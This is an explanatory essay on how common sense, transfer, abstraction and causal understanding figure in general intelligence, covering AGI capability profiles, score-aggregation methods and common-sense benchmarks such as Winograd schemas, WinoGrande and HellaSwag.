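# Common sense, transfer, abstract thought and causal understanding in general intelligence, and how to test for them

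## Four abilities and what a test of them must do

Common sense, transfer of learning, abstract thought and causal understanding are four abilities that researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) often name as parts of human-level general intelligence, the capacity to handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Tests exist for each ability, and AI systems now routinely take them. The results are easy to misread, partly because the abilities overlap and partly because a score is only an indirect measure of an ability.

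An everyday example shows how the four abilities differ. A guest in an unfamiliar kitchen wants hot water, but the kettle does not work. She knows that a kettle must be filled and plugged in, so she checks both. She has never used this make of hob, but she has used others and soon works out how to turn it on. She realizes that a saucepan, like a kettle, is a vessel that holds water and withstands heat. While the pan heats, she plugs the kettle into another socket to find out whether the fault is in the kettle or the wall.

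Her knowledge of water and plugs is *common sense*, the everyday knowledge of objects, events and people that most adults share and rarely state, together with the ability to use it. Her experience with other hobs helps her through *transfer*, the effect of learning one task on learning or performing a different one. (The effect can be harmful. Someone used to gas may put an aluminium pan on an induction hob, where it won't heat properly.) *Abstraction*, which connects the kettle with the pan, means finding a rule or structure that several different-looking cases share and applying it to a new case. Moving the plug draws on *causal understanding*, which is knowing what would change if someone did something differently, or had done so. It gives her evidence that she could not get by watching the cold kettle for longer. If the kettle boils in the second socket, the first socket was at fault.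 If it stays cold, the kettle is more likely to be at fault, though both sockets may be on the same dead circuit.

The four abilities depend on each other even in this example. A plastic jug also holds water, but she needs to know what heat does to plastic to rule it out, so she uses causal knowledge to judge which similarities matter. Her experience with old hobs helps only if she sees a knob and a touch panel as two forms of the same control, which is abstraction. Much of common sense is also knowing what causes what. Still, a person can have one ability without another. For example, a guest who could recite every fact about kettles might never think of using the pan.

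### Why these four keep being named

The grouping is nearly as old as AI research. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), first read at a conference in England in late 1958, proposed a program called the advice taker. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, defined common sense in terms a programmer could use. A program has it if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport, and his car is at home too. From 16 premises, the program should conclude that he must walk to the car. Some premises are plain facts, such as where the car is, and one is a simple piece of causal knowledge, that someone who has gone to a place is then at that place. McCarthy's larger aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do, and he saw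 abstraction as the obstacle. The draughts-playing program of the day could adjust the weight it gave to features of a position, but it could not discover a general principle of play. He mentioned transfer only in passing.

The paper also separates knowing a fact from reasoning with it. McCarthy refused to give the program the ready-made sentence that one can drive from home to the airport. A county with *n* places would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such sentences, or 4,950 for a hundred places, and people don't memorize them all. They know a few general rules and derive the rest, so giving the program the finished sentence would be cheating. This is a greater concern now that AI systems learn from huge collections of text that may well contain the finished sentence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 tests for AI systems, that in common-sense tasks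 it can be hard to tell a system's reasoning from the knowledge it already has.

A further step between the two is selecting the relevant facts. The guest in the kitchen, for example, uses about five of the thousands of things they know about kitchens. In the discussion after McCarthy's talk, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few that matter. In McCarthy's example, a taxi might be cheaper than the car, and the whole plan depends on the time of the flight. McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking and that adding complexity would be easy once the conceptual difficulties were solved, but this did not explain how the machine would select the relevant facts.

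Almost sixty years later, a similar list came from cognitive science. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued that machines would need infants' expectations about objects and other people, causal models of the world, the capacity to build new ideas from parts of old ones, and "learning-to-learn", which they treat as closely related to transfer. This list roughly matches the four abilities. Expectations about objects and people cover much of common sense, and recombining parts of ideas is one form of abstraction.

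Lake and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between moving ice floes. A neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connection strengths change with training, learned the game by trial and error from the screen and the score. After about 924 hours of play, it reached less than a tenth of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for two hours. Later versions reached 96% of the gamer's score, but still needed very long training. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video and then matched the professional within 20 minutes. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining. The researchers argue that people quickly build a causal model of the game from things they already understand.

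Two researchers playing a game they chose themselves is weak evidence, and they more or less admit this by calling the experiment informal. A reviewer made the better objection that the human starts with years of experience and the network with none, so they are not doing the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. If so, the comparison shows that prior knowledge matters but leaves open how a machine has to acquire it.

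They also claim that the abilities depend on one another, and they have firmer numbers to support this. Lake and colleagues had written a program that represents a handwritten character as a set of pen strokes and the relations between them. After practice on five alphabets, it could recognise an unfamiliar character from a single example about as well as people, who err about 4% of the time. The best neural networks with the same practice erred 23% of the time. In their view, the program transfers well because it has the right abstract, causal description of what a character is.

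### Two disputes about the list

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind replied to the article when the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 2017. *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) accepted the list of ingredients but objected to the method. It argued that the handwriting program learned quickly because its designers had built in the pen strokes by hand, using their own long experience of writing. Hand-building might work for physics, which is a mature science, but it is much less clear who would write the model for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues preferred systems that learn their own internal models, and they valued a model for supporting useful action, whether or not it represents the world accurately. Lake and colleagues had said they were neutral on whether the ingredients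 are inborn or learned, so the two sides were closer than the exchange suggests.

The reply does raise the question of whether a machine needs these abilities in human form. If useful action is the standard, a system might find the fault in the kettle in a way no person would. Lake and colleagues themselves say that their argument has little bearing on AI that is not meant to work as people do. More recently, CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* in which Umang Bhatt and his co-authors challenge the comparison with humans, proposing to stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human.

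Researchers also disagree about whether these are separate abilities. Profiles of general intelligence, such as the one Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) base on human cognitive abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide abilities in different ways. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) group common-sense reasoning with social reasoning, list cognitive flexibility separately, and argue that current tests leave all of these largely unmeasured. Test scores give some reason for caution about fine divisions. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 AI systems common-sense tests with different labels (social, physical and so on), along with tasks from the same areas. If the labels matched real sub-skills, each test should have best predicted performance on tasks in its own area. Overall, scores on matched tests and tasks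 correlated less closely than scores on mismatched ones. This result concerns only divisions within common sense, and poor tests could explain it as easily as a single underlying ability could, so it does not settle whether the four abilities are distinct.

### What a language model is and how people test it

Most of the AI systems that take such tests today are language models. A language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its connection strengths so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. To produce an answer, the software picks a next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Many models now also accept images. A *frontier model* is one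 of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

There are two common ways to test one. In the first, the model writes nothing. The tester supplies a question *x* and, for each answer option *a* with words *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, reads off how probable the model makes that option:

score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*a*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + … + log *p*(*a*ₙ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)]

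The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice, and dividing by *n* keeps long options from losing just because of their length. Gevers and Daelemans scored all their systems this way. Where the same few labels recurred as answers, they also subtracted each label's log probability when "N/A" replaced the question, because some words are more likely than others regardless of the question.

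In the second way, the model writes an answer and a program compares it with the answer key. This is closer to how people use the systems, but the program can mark a right answer wrong if it is in an unexpected form. Of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least in part on an exact match with the key.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose a psychologist writes a test of 200 short problems set in the kitchen. In one, a full, plugged-in kettle stays cold, and the test-taker must choose which of four things the guest should try next. Each problem is an *item*. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of school arithmetic problems in words. The *construct* is the ability the psychologist wants to measure, in this case causal understanding. It is distinct from the score, as a fever is distinct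 from the reading on a thermometer. The *human baseline* is the score of human test-takers on the same items, say 94% for fifty paid students, and it means little unless one knows who they were and how they took the test. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison to people.

*Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. The kitchen test would have little of it if "try another socket" were such common advice that a system could choose it without understanding why. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of benchmarks offered some evidence about their construct validity. *Criterion validity* is how well the score predicts performance on other tasks that need the same ability. The kitchen test would have more of it if the systems that did well on kettles also tended to find the fault in a bicycle lamp.

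Gevers and Daelemans examined that question for the common-sense benchmarks. Systems that scored high on one of them, WinoGrande, also tended to do well on stories about characters with mistaken beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean the systems ranked in the same order on both tests). They found no statistically significant positive link for understanding indirect requests. They tested openly available models of modest size, and frontier models might behave differently.

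A score can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. *Contamination* means that a system's training data includes test items or close variants of them, as when someone posts the kitchen problems and their answers on a website before the developers collect their text. A *shortcut* is a surface pattern that gives the right answer without the ability. Gevers and Daelemans used a version of TimeDial, a test about time in conversations, in which the correct option was always in the same position, so a system shown the options in order could get full marks by always picking that position. The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. The model in the GSM8K paper had a calculator, for instance, while Bean and colleagues prefer to have the arithmetic handled inside the benchmark, so that scores do not vary with the set-up.

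A score can therefore understate or overstate a model's ability. A model that traces the fault to the socket but writes a sentence where the scoring program expects a letter gets no credit. Researchers worry more about scores that overstate ability. In *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observed that AI systems exceed human scores on many benchmarks for humanlike abilities but still struggle, in unhumanlike ways, with real tasks that call for those abilities.

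The definitions imply much of what a fair test requires. A common sense item must leave the everyday fact unstated, because a problem that mentions the unplugged kettle gives away part of the answer. Testing transfer requires comparing learners who had the earlier experience with learners who did not, or comparing one learner's results before and after it. A test of abstraction needs new cases that look different from the old ones, but a case that looks different to a person may still be familiar to a system that has processed much of the internet. A test of causal understanding needs questions whose answers change when somebody acts. "What usually goes with a cold kettle?" is a question about association, and a system could answer it from text alone without understanding what moving the plug would do.

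## What a profile of general intelligence lists and how its scores are combined

Even a good test of causal understanding covers only one ability. To judge how close a system comes to human-level general intelligence, researchers need a list of the abilities that count and, if they want a single figure, a rule for combining the scores. A *capability profile* is such a list with a separate score for each ability. Two recent proposals, one led by the Center for AI Safety and the other by Google DeepMind, take their lists from research on people.

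### How psychologists arrived at their list

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on other kinds too. He explained this by a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or *g*, and later researchers found the same pattern across many populations and sets of tests (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

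*Factor analysis* is a method for finding such hidden quantities. A researcher gives many tests to many people, works out how closely each pair of tests correlates, and looks for a small number of factors that would produce those correlations. In the simplest version, the score of person *i* on test *j*, in standard units, is

*z*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g*ᵢ is the person's level on the general factor, λⱼ (the test's *loading*) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else, including luck. If the *e* terms of different tests are unrelated, two tests with loadings of 0.7 should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If a vocabulary test and a general knowledge test with these loadings correlate at 0.75 instead, they must share something besides *g*, so the researcher adds another factor, perhaps for acquired knowledge.

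The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory came out of about a century of such work. Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized knowledge, which they have already acquired. John Horn extended Cattell's scheme, and in a 1993 survey of factor analyses, John Carroll arranged the findings in three layers. *g* is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

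The weighted sum of people's test scores that captures the most variation (the *first principal component*) typically accounts for 40–60% of it. For example, if five tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the share is (1 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 52%. Psychologists still disagree about whether test scores correlate because of one underlying capacity or because the tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes.

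Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult knows that a glass bottle will probably break if it falls on concrete, so a question about it has little effect on the correlations between test scores. Common sense is, by definition, mostly knowledge of this kind. A list based on differences between people could therefore miss things that all people have and machines lack.

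### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each and added up the points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, or 58% in an earlier version of the paper.

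| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
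| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
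| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides into smaller lines, and a model usually earns the points on a line by reaching a pass mark. Common sense is worth 2 points, which a model gets if it exceeds 85% on PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, and 80% on a set of everyday moral judgements, without a search tool. There is no partial credit for a near miss, such as 84% on PIQA. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got the full 2 points, so the profile can't show whether common sense improved between them.

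Induction, worth 4 points, is scored on a finer scale. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and supplies the missing piece. They present the puzzles once as pictures and once in words. In each format, a model gets nothing if it scores below the human median, 1 point between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 2 points at the 90th or above. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points. Adaptation is worth a single point, which a model gets for making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, the test-taker has to infer a sorting rule from feedback on each attempt, and the rule then changes without warning. GPT-5 did not earn the point.

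GPT-5's most conspicuous gap is its zero for long-term storage. The storage tasks include recalling the ending of a novel draft from the day before and applying a balance-sheet format the user explained earlier in the week. Both models produced ideas fluently from what they had learned in training, but made up facts often enough to get none of the 4 points for accuracy. On speed, they earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic, but none for the other seven tasks, several of which require sound or images.

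Hendrycks and colleagues meant people to apply the scheme by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so it doesn't depend on one fixed set of questions. As a result, two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of a 2025 model, not the current level of AI.

### DeepMind's framework and its human baseline

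The DeepMind framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and switching between tasks. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

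In their protocol, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, keeping the items private and having an independent party check the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. This would give a firmer comparison with people than most of the earlier pass marks do. Hendrycks and colleagues took some of those marks from human results, such as 86% on a logic benchmark, but they state no human comparison for others, such as 95% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark.

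Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities correlate, so the true share is higher, though still well under half. A system that met this standard would therefore have fewer weaknesses than most people.

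The framework has no results yet. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for profiling real ones. Good tests are most lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests that do exist are public, so models may have trained on them.

### Where the four abilities fall

Neither list has a main heading for common sense, transfer, abstraction or causal understanding. The table gives their nearest places.

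| Ability | Ten-domain scheme (2025) | DeepMind's framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | A line under general knowledge (2 points); parts of reading and of visual perception | Commonsense knowledge, under memory; commonsense problem solving, under problem solving |
| Transfer | No line; adaptation (1 point) comes nearest | No line; concept formation, under learning, and analogical reasoning come nearest |
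| Abstraction | Induction (4 points); visual reasoning (2 points) | Concept formation, under learning; inductive and analogical reasoning, under reasoning; fluid reasoning, under problem solving |
| Causal understanding | No line; some commonsense questions touch on it | Causal knowledge and causal problem solving, both as parts of common sense |

In the ten-domain scheme, common sense, induction, visual reasoning and adaptation are together worth 9 of the 100 points, of which GPT-5 earned 4. A system could lose all 9 and still score 91%. The domain a test is placed in also affects which weakness a low score suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues use WinoGrande, which other researchers treat as a common-sense benchmark, to test reading single sentences. A model that failed it because it lacked everyday knowledge would appear to be bad at reading.

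If a profile has no separate line for an ability, its absence can go unnoticed. One of the sample commonsense questions is what will probably happen if a glass bottle falls on a concrete floor. It is about cause and effect, but "glass", "concrete" and "break" occur together so often in text that a model could answer by association. No line covers what would follow if somebody acted on a situation, or how things would have gone had they acted differently. The DeepMind framework does name causal problem solving, but in the same faculty as mathematics and programming. If testers average the tasks within a faculty, which Burnell and colleagues mention as the simplest approach, good results in mathematics and programming could hide a weakness in causal problem solving.

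The profiles cover transfer least well. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a model still remembers a new balance-sheet format days later, but not whether knowing one format helps it learn the next. Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning, but they also don't compare learners who have relevant experience with learners who don't. Without that comparison, a high score could come from transfer or from direct practice on very similar tasks, even if, as one could argue, transfer is a feature of all the abilities and new tasks test it anyway. The distinction is central for the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that benchmarks measure skill and that enough training data can produce skill.

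### Adding up the scores

A system that scores 70 in each of ten domains has the same average as one that scores 100 in seven domains and 0 in the other three. Whether the two are equally close to general intelligence depends on how far a strength in one domain should make up for a weakness in another.

The *power mean* turns this choice into a number, *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ it is

*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*]^(1/*p*)

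With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. The even system scores 70 at every value of *p*. The uneven one scores 70 at *p* = 1, 49 at *p* = 0.5, and 0 at *p* = 0 and below, because a single zero makes the product zero.

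Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because a system that fails completely at memory or perception can still look general. His alternative averages the power mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

AGI(AUC) = ½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*ₚ d*p*

On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24%, down from its earlier total of 58%, and GPT-4 scores 7%, down from 27%. Most of the drop comes from domains where the models score at or near zero.

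He argues that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs somewhere to store what one has learned. How much this matters depends on how many abilities each task needs. If every task needs just one ability, chosen at random, a system's overall success rate is the arithmetic mean of its success rates on the separate abilities. If every task needs all ten, and success on each is independent, the overall rate is the product of the ten rates, so a zero on any ability makes the overall rate zero. Real tasks lie somewhere in between, so the choice of *p* is partly a guess about what tasks require. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how weakness in a given faculty affects real-world performance.

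Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that a system with no long-term storage could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also describe how developers cover for such gaps, for example by giving a model a very long text to work from in place of a memory. They think this works for a while but takes a lot of computation, and fails on tasks where information builds up over days or weeks.

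However, there are good reasons to let strengths offset weaknesses. People with poor memories can write things down, which works well for many purposes. A deaf person might score zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Fourati's measure penalizes such cases heavily. It gives a system with nine perfect scores and one zero a little under 40%, less than a system that scores 40% on everything. This is hard to accept as a ranking of general ability.

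The figures also depend on technical choices. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formulas work, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the exact value is 0. If one of ten domains scores zero, making that number a thousand times larger would double the mean. The results also depend on how the abilities are divided. When Fourati takes geometric means within domains, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, and its auditory processing score drops from 60% to nearly zero because it earned no points for phonetics, rhythm or music. Finer divisions tend to produce more zeros, but they don't change an arithmetic mean as long as the weights stay the same.

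In support of the 24% score for GPT-5, Fourati points out that it is closer than the 58% score to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of rule-finding puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. He makes a similar comparison for GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance, and results on an easier benchmark would have been closer to 58%.

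### Whether machine abilities divide as human ones do

A deeper objection is that the list itself may not suit machines. CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and abilities that vary separately in people may vary together in machines or form different groups. On-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the same need not hold for AI. They weighted the domains equally because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine.

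Researchers can check for a general factor in models by running the same statistics they use on people, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They interpreted it as achievement, closer to crystallized knowledge than to fluid reasoning. Krakauer's own data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% typical of people.

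Taken at face value, this means that five benchmarks provide little more information than one, but the models' release dates or sizes could also explain the pattern. Newer models are better at nearly everything, they learn from much the same text, and their developers aim at known benchmarks. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, and release date could play the role of age here. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for size. When his statistical model accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The remaining capabilities also predicted results on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than an approach based on the usual laws relating size to performance.

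The general factor may also have weakened as models changed. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that the later group, with just four models, is too small to establish a change. The larger analysis, of nineteen models, is more suggestive. Its second component, which explained about 7% of the variation, grouped school arithmetic with programming, and competition mathematics with hard science questions, whereas the ten-domain scheme puts both kinds of mathematics in one domain. Nineteen models are not many, but one would expect this sort of split if machine abilities divided differently from human ones.

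These analyses can't show that a profile is redundant, because their benchmarks leave out most of the abilities it lists. None of the five covers storage of new memories, hearing or speed. Even if Krakauer had included a memory test, memory could not have appeared as a factor if every model scored zero, because the scores would not vary. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term storage are informative regardless of how abilities correlate across models.

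This supports the most natural reply to the objection, which is that the list is a checklist of what people can do. If the aim is human-level intelligence, a system that can't remember what happened yesterday falls short whether or not memory is a separate factor in machines. Burnell and colleagues similarly assess what a system achieves rather than how. They expect that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have some that people lack.

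The reply supports using the list to choose what to test, but it doesn't justify using the human tests too. A psychologist can learn a good deal about a person from Raven's matrices because, among people, scores on the puzzles correlate with performance on many other tasks. A model that scores at the 90th percentile has shown only that it can solve Raven's matrices. A separate test is needed to show whether it can also find the rule in a medical chart or an unfamiliar game.

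## Tests of common sense in written language

In the ten-domain scheme, a model gets its two points for common sense by passing two written tests. Researchers have built many such tests because they are cheap to run and a program can mark them. A typical test is at first very easy for people and hard for machines. A few years later the machines catch up, and researchers disagree about what the machines have learned.

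### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one of the best-known tests in 2011 and described it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern the following year. Each item, a *Winograd schema*, is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) gives a classic example: "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big." The test-taker has to say which object "it" refers to, in this case the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer is the suitcase.

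Grammar doesn't settle what "it" refers to, since both nouns are singular and come before the pronoun. The reader has to know that a thing fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container.

Changing only one word is a way to stop a program from doing well just by counting how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. Such a program would pick the noun that goes best with the rest of the sentence. Because the two sentences are almost identical, it would pick the same noun both times and get exactly one of them right, unless the changed word altered its choice. Over many pairs it would score 50%, the same as guessing. To keep the changed word from giving away the answer, the designers looked for words that go about equally well with either noun.

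The test worked for several years. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the original 285 examples appeared in 2018 and scored 57.1%. A year later, a language model scored 90.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% by then. All were large language models that had been trained on general text and then *fine-tuned*, which means trained further on problems of this kind. Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to design the test.

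Language models also rely on statistics about words, though far richer ones than counts of neighbouring pairs. A model can replace "it" with each noun and compare the probabilities of the two complete sentences. A right answer could come from knowledge about containers or from some regularity in how people write about things that don't fit. Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell which, since a system trained on many pronoun puzzles may have learned patterns specific to those puzzles. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already raised the question of whether high scores on such tests justified the conclusion that a system had common sense.

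### A filter for easy items

One response was *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), a bigger test without the giveaways. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 problems in the Winograd style, with a blank in place of the pronoun, as in "because the _ was too big". To keep the sentences varied, the workers started from a random topic from a how-to article. Other workers then checked that the answers were clear to people.

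A set of individually good sentences can still contain a pattern. If the workers happened to make the second-named object the culprit more often than the first, for example, a model could score well by learning this habit. *WinoGrande* deals with such patterns through a filter called AFLite, which *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes. It works in five steps:

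1. A fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa, converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its wording.
2. The program draws a random part of the data and trains a linear classifier on it. The classifier predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers and can do nothing more complicated. The program repeats this with many random parts.
3. For each item, the program works out what share of the classifiers predict the answer correctly without having trained on that item.
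4. It discards the most predictable items among those that more than 75% of the classifiers get right.
5. It starts again with the remaining items.

If 80 out of 100 classifiers get the trophy sentence right, the sentence becomes a candidate for removal. Each classifier only computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the sentence. That isn't enough to work out whether a trophy fits in a suitcase, so the numbers must contain some other clue to the answer. The filter kept 12,282 items, a little over a quarter of the total.

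The weakness of this argument is that the numbers come from a language model already trained on such problems. If RoBERTa has solved an item by legitimate means, the numbers may contain the answer, and the filter will remove a good item. The filtered set may therefore be hard partly because it leaves out items that one 2019 model could solve.

WinoGrande's difficulty was temporary. People scored 94% and the best model at the time scored 79.1%, but GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, according to Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) in *WinoWhat*. They also note two ways in which WinoGrande is less strict than the original Winograd Schema Challenge. Some items have no twin, a nearly identical sentence with the opposite answer, so a model can get them right without having to change its answer. And because the answers to the official test items are secret, researchers usually report results on a set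 of 1,267 items with public answers. Sakaguchi and colleagues, who created WinoGrande, concluded that a fixed benchmark would no longer last and that test-makers would have to keep producing new items as models improved.

### Endings, motives and household tasks

Other benchmarks test understanding of everyday situations directly. *HellaSwag* (2019), by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, gives the opening of a short passage and four possible endings. In one item, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The wrong endings stay on the subject but make little sense. In an item about driving, one wrong ending is that the driver stops at a red light for no more than two seconds. HellaSwag replaced a similar test called SWAG, on which people scored 88%. The best models at first scored under 60% on SWAG,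 but a new model reached 86% within months of SWAG's release.

Social IQA consists of questions about people's motives and reactions, each with three possible answers. A question in its style might be what Robin will want to do next after spilling soup on a guest's coat: ask for more soup, offer to pay for the cleaning, or try the coat on. Physical IQA, the PIQA of the ten-domain scheme, gives a practical goal and two methods. For example, the goal might be to dry wet shoes overnight, and the methods to stuff them with newspaper or with plastic bags. The test uses only text.

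Researchers often score all of these by log-likelihood, averaged over the words of each option. Suppose the right ending of a story has eight words, each with a probability of 0.3, and a wrong ending has four words, each with a probability of 0.2. The logarithms add up to −9.6 for the right ending and −6.4 for the wrong one, so the wrong ending would score higher on the raw totals only because it is shorter. Dividing by the number of words gives −1.2 for the right ending and −1.6 for the wrong one, so the right ending scores higher.

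Averaging doesn't remove every such effect. An ending can also get a high score because it is well written, whatever the story before it. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025), an audit first released as *What the HellaSwag?*, checks HellaSwag for this fault, among others. If a model can find the answer from the grammar or plausibility of the endings alone, the item doesn't test whether it can draw an inference from the situation. The audit also checks for nonsensical text, which does the most damage in the opening or the correct ending, and for items without exactly one right answer. Its cleaned-up version of the benchmark, GoldenSwag, keeps about 1,500 of roughly 10,000 items. The removed items aren't necessarily all worthless, since the number depends on how strict the filter is, but so many removals are a reason to doubt the benchmark. Developers still report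 HellaSwag scores for new models.

### Who decides the right answer

Scoring each item against one right answer assumes that people agree on that answer. In common-sense tests, the answer key usually reflects the judgement of the test's makers or of a few paid annotators. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) cites audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the answers.

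Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts had earlier measured how far people agree about common sense. CSSLab, the laboratory Watts directs, summarizes their 2024 study in *Commonsensicality*. In the study, 2,046 people each rated 50 short statements from a set of 4,407, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Some statements got broad support. For example, 89% agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic. Others divided people, such as the saying that 80% of success is showing up, which 12 of 21 raters accepted. In SciTechDaily, Watts said of common sense that "we very often disagree with each other about what it says".

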